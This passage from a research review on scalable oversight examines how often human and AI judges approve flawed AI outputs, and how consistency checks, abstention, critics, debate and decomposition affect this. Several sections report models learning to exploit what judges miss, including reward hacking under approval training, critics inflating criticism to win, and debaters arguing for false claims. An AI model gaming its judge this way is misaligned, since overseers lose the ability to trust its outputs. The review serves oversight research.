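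Recchia and colleagues also checked whether judges could identify the actual error. The clinician did so for 34% of the flawed medical solutions. An ordinary FPR doesn't measure this, because a judge who rejects a flawed solution for the wrong reason is still scored as correct. That judge might approve the next solution with the same flaw. In one programming test, judges had to find the fault in arguments that reached the right verdict by bad reasoning. Human experts succeeded 26% of the time and the best model 40%.

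Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the flaws in their collections may differ from those of deceptive models or of models trained to win debates. Training on approval creates the same problem because it removes the errors that the judge catches. To measure how often judges miss the remaining errors, researchers need to test them on the trained model's outputs, using tasks whose answers the researchers know and the judges do not. Wen and colleagues used this design in their reading experiment and found a rise in the FPR, which flaws planted in the original model's answers would probably not have revealed.

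### Better judges, later outcomes and proof

Researchers can use natural errors if experts are available to check less expert judges. This assumes that the experts are right. Suppose that in the hard case the experts approve every good output and a fifth of the bad ones, and that the ordinary judge also approves all of those bad ones. Measured against the experts, the judge's FPR is 50% instead of 60%, and its TPR is 83% instead of 70%. The corrected estimate of the share of good outputs is then 36%, which is the share the experts would approve, while the true share is 20%. If developers have already trained the model on expert approval, its remaining errors are likely to be ones that experts also miss.

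In other tasks, the answer becomes known later. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tests AI forecasters on 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. A bridge design or a business plan can also fail visibly after a reviewer approves it. Checking outputs against later outcomes lets evaluators count the model's natural errors, including those that survived training, and directly measure what share of the outputs people used were misleading.

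But some outcomes are never observed. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a prediction that a suspect will commit another crime, which nobody can check if the suspect stays in jail. Likewise, if a developer discards rejected outputs, nobody learns which of them were good, so the TPR remains unknown. Errors that cause no visible failure also go uncounted. If an action could cause a catastrophe, its outcome would reveal the error too late to prevent the harm.

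Researchers can score human referees against a formal proof checker, as suggested earlier, without needing a better human judge or a long wait. If a trained model wrote the proofs, the errors would be natural. But people may err more often when they judge a research plan or the meaning of an experiment than when they check proofs. Automatic standards less rigorous than a proof checker can also be wrong. In *RTLReviewBench*, most AI reviewers seemed to miss 30% to 50% of one group of bugs until the researchers audited the simulations that defined what counted as a bug.

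### Consistency checks

Some errors can be detected even when nobody knows the right answer. Fluri and colleagues look for sets of answers that cannot all be true. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program much stronger than any human, on 200,000 artificial positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or mirroring the board does not change who should win. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. A chess beginner could see that at least one rating in each of these cases was wrong. A search designed to find inconsistencies found up to nine times more of the larger ones than random sampling did.

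Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the probability of a future event and, separately, of its opposite. In 10.9% of pairs, the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%, so at least one of them was off by more than 10 points. These checks give a minimum amount of error, and the researchers stress that passing them does not show that a model is right.

How closely consistency tracks accuracy depends on the consistency check and the questions. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) compared forecasters' consistency with their later accuracy and found correlations from −0.36 to 0.92. Checks on conditional probabilities correlated most strongly with accuracy. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the other checks.

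Correcting inconsistencies does not necessarily correct errors. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had a language model reconcile related forecasts by GPT-5.1. This removed all the measured inconsistency but made the forecasts about 4% less accurate. A model they trained for this task removed most of the inconsistency and improved accuracy by 9%, partly by using the reasoning behind each forecast.

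Researchers can apply the same checks to human judges. If a judge reverses the verdict on 20% of outputs when someone rewords them without changing their meaning, at least 10% of all the verdicts, before and after rewording, are wrong. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested 20 graduate-level judges and found high rates of inconsistency on complex answers. Consistency checks are better at exposing erratic judgment than the systematic errors that a model can learn to exploit, because a judge who makes the same mistake every time is still consistent.

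A convincing explanation for a verdict is weak evidence that the verdict is correct. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when AI judges disagreed with human labels, about two thirds of their explanations still supported their verdicts.

### Extrapolating from easier tasks

Most of these methods measure error rates on tasks that people can check. A developer who needs the rates for harder tasks has to extrapolate, and small errors in the extrapolated rates can make the correction formula give an impossible result. In the earlier illustration with time horizons, tasks in the easy, middle and hard cases were one ninth, one and four times as long as the model's horizon. Suppose a developer knows the judge's rates in the first two cases and draws a straight line through them against the logarithm of task length. The line predicts an FPR of 69% and a TPR of 74% in the hard case, where the true rates are 60%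 and 70%. These predictions are off by only nine and four points, but they lead to an estimate that about −145% of outputs are good.

Reporting a range would be more honest. If the developer knows that the true positive rate is 70% but knows only that the false positive rate is between 50% and 62%, the share of good outputs could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

The trend may also not hold, because J could fall quickly after declining slowly over a wide range of easier tasks. A reviewer who can follow every step of a proof may catch most errors, but be unable to follow a slightly longer one and have to rely on how confident it sounds. In a longer version of their paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest that uncertain judges may rely more on mental shortcuts, such as favouring answers that are fluent or fit what they already believe.

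The model's behaviour may change as well. On easy questions, the truth is usually easiest to defend. Recchia and colleagues expect AI debaters to argue more often for false or doubtful claims if telling the truth gives them less of an advantage on harder questions. They distinguish this from judges becoming less reliable without rewarding dishonesty. Either would lower judges' accuracy, so plotting accuracy against difficulty would not show which had happened. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know whether the flaws that debaters point out are real, which is one purpose of *FindTheFlaws*.

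A developer can test an extrapolation by predicting the error rates on the hardest tasks that experts can still check, then measuring them. A failed prediction would show that the trend is unreliable, while a successful one would support it up to that level of difficulty. However, error rates are most likely to change suddenly just beyond that level, where even experts can no longer follow the work.

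## Can errors be kept rare by changing what people judge?

Developers can collect verdicts only on tasks that people judge well and hope that the model extends what it learns to harder ones. They can also make the judgment easier in ways such as supplying evidence, having a second AI system criticise the output, or splitting a question into smaller ones. This help is meant to lower the false positive rate (FPR), raise the true positive rate (TPR), or both.

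### Training on easier tasks

If people judge only easy work, the labels resemble those of the easy case, where 2.4% of approved outputs are bad. People get no better at judging hard work, but their verdicts on it no longer enter training. Any rise in p, the model's share of good outputs on hard tasks, then depends on easy-to-hard generalisation, in which training on easy tasks improves performance on hard ones.

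Early results were encouraging. In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. Sun and colleagues reported the same year that the benefits of fine-tuning on easy problems did not always carry over to harder ones, but that reward models trained on easy problems could generalize to the harder ones.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found more limited generalization. They used the answers of thousands of language models to rank the questions in six datasets by difficulty, and divided each dataset into ten levels. They then fine-tuned models on one level and tested them on the others. The gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, until some models scored lower than before fine-tuning.

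This evidence against the remedy is weaker than it seems, because Kordi and colleagues measured how hard questions were for models, which was only weakly related to how hard they were for people. A question that no person can judge may be no harder for the model than the questions it trained on.

The training method also affects how well models generalize to larger problems. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on problems about small graphs and tested them on larger ones. Every method except plain fine-tuning improved performance on the larger graphs, and reinforcement learning with GRPO helped most. But the gains were close to zero or negative when the same procedures appeared in a different representation. Work beyond human competence may differ from the training tasks in kind as well as size, as a judgment about an experiment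 differs from a proof.

Training on labels from easy tasks also doesn't determine whether the model learns to favor good answers or answers that people approve of, because the two rules give different results only on hard tasks, where nobody is checking.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when something else is more salient to a model than the truth. One method trained a linear probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder material. Others used no correct labels. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were true, the results of nearly all the methods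 tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth.

The easy-to-hard probe did better at detecting malicious computer commands. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, while no other method exceeded 75% when nearly all the training examples were safe. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it did so only 67% of the time. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, so a stronger training method might still find the truth more reliably.

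Bowkis and colleagues raise a problem that better average results would not solve. Suppose a developer wants an AI system to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, and trains it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure honesty badly, success at predicting them is little evidence that the system can design good experiments. The developer can check whether the skill carried over only by judging the experiments, which was the original difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues think the problem could be solved by a theory of generalisation good enough to predict whether the skill will carry over, or by better judgment of the hard task itself.

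### Letting judges abstain

A judge who can abstain chooses which tasks to leave out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how much this can help. Participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, chose which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85.

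Only 27.6% of the judgments met that standard. The author calculates that participants were right about 56% of the time on the rest, barely better than chance. A developer who kept only the confident judgments would have better labels but none for nearly three quarters of the questions, including most of the hard ones. Abstention therefore still depends on generalisation, because a model can extend labels to unlabelled work only if that work resembles what people labelled.

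How much abstention helps depends on whether judges are less confident when they are wrong. The illustration below, also the author's own, applies three patterns of doubt to the hard case, where 20% of outputs are good.

| When the judge abstains | Outputs labelled | Overall error rate | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 of 100 | 54% | 77% |
| On three quarters of the wrong verdicts and a quarter of the right ones | 48 of 100 | 28% | 53% |
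| On half of each | 50 of 100 | 54% | 77% |
| On a quarter of the wrong verdicts and three quarters of the right ones | 52 of 100 | 78% | 91% |

In the second row, abstention lowers the FPR among labelled outputs from 60% to 33% and raises the TPR from 70% to 88%. More than half of the approved outputs are still bad because the model produces few good ones. In the last row, the judge is confidently wrong, so abstention removes mostly correct labels.

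Real judges are often overconfident. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with differing views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Participants were right less often than their confidence implied, and the gap was widest when they were more than 80% confident. Participants in the study by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also chose the option to say they were unsure too rarely.

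In reinforcement learning, the developer must also decide what reward to give when a judge abstains. If an abstention counts as a rejection, the model learns to avoid work that judges find unfamiliar, even when that work is good, which has the same effect as lowering the TPR.

### When research increases confidence in a wrong answer

In an influential study by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. This seemed to show that even simple assistance works. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suspect that part of the gain came from knowledge that the people had and the model lacked. The participants may have answered from their own knowledge when they could and accepted the model's answer otherwise.

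On a set of exam-style questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest among those who sent none. The pattern held in a replication with a stronger model, but not on questions about long stories, which participants could not have answered from prior knowledge. The evidence is indirect, because harder questions could lead people both to send more messages and to make more mistakes.

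If the explanation is right, the gain will disappear as models improve. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest, and the model is right 60% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score 68%, compared with 60% for the model alone. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the person adds nothing. On the questions the person can't answer, they accept right and wrong answers alike, so Youden's index (J) is zero however good the model is.

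Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, surgery or the constructed language Lojban, and could chat with GPT-3.5 as they did so. Half of them also saw arguments the model had written for both answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it scored 69%, significantly worse than the model alone, and those who also saw the arguments scored 73%, which was not significantly worse.

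The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions in the same fields. They saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group scored 73% and the other group scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. Someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%.

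Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, though less so in those cases. Many treated the absence of contradicting evidence as support. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

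Recchia and colleagues report accuracy but not the FPR. If participants without the suggestions accepted 90% of GPT-4's correct answers, their accuracy implies that they also accepted about three quarters of its wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.16. Both models are now old, and the researchers stress that they tested only simple forms of help. The experiments still show that people with extra time and an AI assistant may be no more accurate than if they had trusted the model.

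### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, got better results by changing both which cases people judged and what they saw. The task was to decide whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers took the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. The AI rater judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several human raters.

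However, the AI rater's accuracy fell to 60.5% on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, while the human majority was right on 71.3% of them. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This resembles abstention, except that the AI system abstained and people labelled the cases it left.

The researchers next tried nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. Only one significantly improved individual raters' accuracy: showing them the AI's search results and the passages it had selected as evidence, without its reasoning or verdict.

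| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI rater was right | Accuracy when the AI rater was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI rater | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Showing people everything helped most when the AI rater was right but misled them when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence also helped when the rater was right, and it did no significant harm when the rater was wrong. With evidence and a majority vote, people judged 84.5% of the uncertain sentences correctly, which raised the accuracy of the whole procedure to 91.3%. These people improved on what the AI system could do alone, unlike the participants in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues.

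Practice may explain some of the final gain, because the raters with evidence took part later than the unassisted raters they were compared with, and some had already done the task. By a third round, individual unassisted raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. In that round, evidence gave no significant benefit on the uncertain sentences, and showing the AI rater's verdict, reasoning and confidence made people less accurate. The reference answers came from careful human raters, so the task was within human competence.

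People can benefit from seeing a verdict if they can check it quickly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant for debt cases in which the defendant never responds. It recommends whether each legal requirement is met and cites the relevant passages in the case file. In a test with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. Gains were largest on requirements that involved searching many documents. The students were judging court filings rather than AI outputs. The files averaged 55 pages, so the main difficulty was probably finding the evidence rather than understanding it.

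Judges would need to improve much more in the hard case. Their false positive rate would have to fall from 60% to 17.5%, with the true positive rate unchanged, for even half of the approved outputs to be good, and to about 2% for 90% of them to be good.

### Critics and debate

A critic is an AI system that looks for flaws in an output before a person judges it. It can lower the judge's FPR by finding real flaws. But critics also invent problems, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work on summaries and code. An invented problem can lead the judge to reject a good output, which lowers the TPR. A critic therefore helps only if it lowers the FPR enough to make up for any fall in the TPR.

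Debate lets each side answer the other's arguments. Its supporters hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, which would give honest debaters an advantage even when the judge knows less than they do. Two recent studies with human judges support this. Each compared debate with a single AI adviser that the researchers assigned to argue for the right answer about half the time.

| Study | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
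|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar technologies | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The first study deliberately included many people with false beliefs about the technology, which explains why accuracy began below 50%. After debate, they were still wrong 42% of the time. When groups of judges voted after a debate, with more weight given to confident judges, accuracy reached 65.3%. Further discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy.

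A single adviser can often talk a judge out of a correct answer. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Judges ended with the right answer in only 49.3% of those sessions.

However, an adviser who is wrong half the time is an easy baseline to beat. A strong model that chose its own answers would usually be right, so people could do well by trusting it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method of this kind had helped human judges do better than they would with a frontier model that chose which answer to defend. Jain and colleagues came close, since their procedure beat the AI rater alone, but a one-round debate was among the forms of help that did not improve accuracy.

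These studies used fixed models. When developers train a model on approval, the FPR can rise as the model learns what the judge misses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can prevent this. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's reward rose while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. With a critic that trained alongside the model, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% with rewards based on the correct answers. With the critic, accuracy also did not decline after its peak, which was the larger benefit because developers without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

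The critic can also learn to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every time. The judge was then rejecting nearly everything, which makes the false positive rate low but the true positive rate just as low. Limiting criticisms to 150 words prevented the critic from winning this way, but sometimes left too little room to explain a real flaw. Nobody has shown that the same limit would work with human judges on tasks less clear-cut than mathematics.

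*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also describes a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and model, but the rate fell in all four games as the model grew stronger.

### Assistants that share the model's mistakes

A critic lowers the FPR only if it notices mistakes that the person misses. It may not if it resembles the model that made them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. For questions with two possible answers, the basic formula is

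similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

If two models are each right on 90% of two-option questions and their errors are independent, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the models' confidence and, on questions with more than two options, counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

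Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may differ among current ones.

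Suppose that in the hard case, a person has an AI assistant that catches 70% of the bad outputs they would have approved and causes no wrong rejections. By the author's calculation, the FPR falls from 60% to 18%, and about half of the approved outputs are bad. If the assistant shares most of the model's blind spots and catches only 20%, the FPR is 48% and 73% of the approved outputs are bad.

Using different kinds of judges may help. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with AI judges, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not improve panels of seven copies of one model. Goel and colleagues likewise found that student models in weak-to-strong training gained more when their mistakes differed from their supervisor's. People may therefore remain useful even when they are less accurate than AI judges. Jain and colleagues tested a procedure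 that worked because human accuracy fell less than the AI rater's on sentences where the AI rater's confidence was low.

### Splitting a question into smaller ones

Decomposition replaces one hard judgment with several easier ones. The developer hopes people will have a higher TPR and a lower FPR on the parts than on the whole. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the parts will still require difficult judgment. For example, someone assessing whether an AI system is safe must judge the relevance of an experiment on a different, specially trained model. Experts may disagree about that even when they agree on every measurement. Decomposition can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true in safety research.

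Small errors on the parts also add up. Suppose a person checks an argument in 20 steps, approves 98% of sound steps and 20% of flawed ones, and accepts the argument only if every step passes. If the errors are independent, a sound argument passes 67% of the time and an argument with one flawed step passes 14% of the time. But an argument whose steps are all sound but wrongly combined also passes 67% of the time, so J is zero for that kind of mistake.

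The second problem that Bowkis and colleagues raise is how to combine the parts. Debate usually breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is true, but a safety assessment has to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that may share the same weaknesses. Suppose ten studies each found a result that is three times as likely if a system is safe as if it is unsafe. Together they favour safety by a factor of about 59,000 if they are independent, but by a factor of only three if they all repeat the same evidence.

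These connections can be hard to find because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, studies can depend on each other as a group even when no two of them seem related. A person could partly avoid this problem by relying on a few key studies, but would then have to trust whoever chose them, possibly an AI system. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having AI systems condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring those studies by how well another system can use them to predict the original findings. People would then have less to read and fewer connections to work out, but would still have to judge what the new studies imply.
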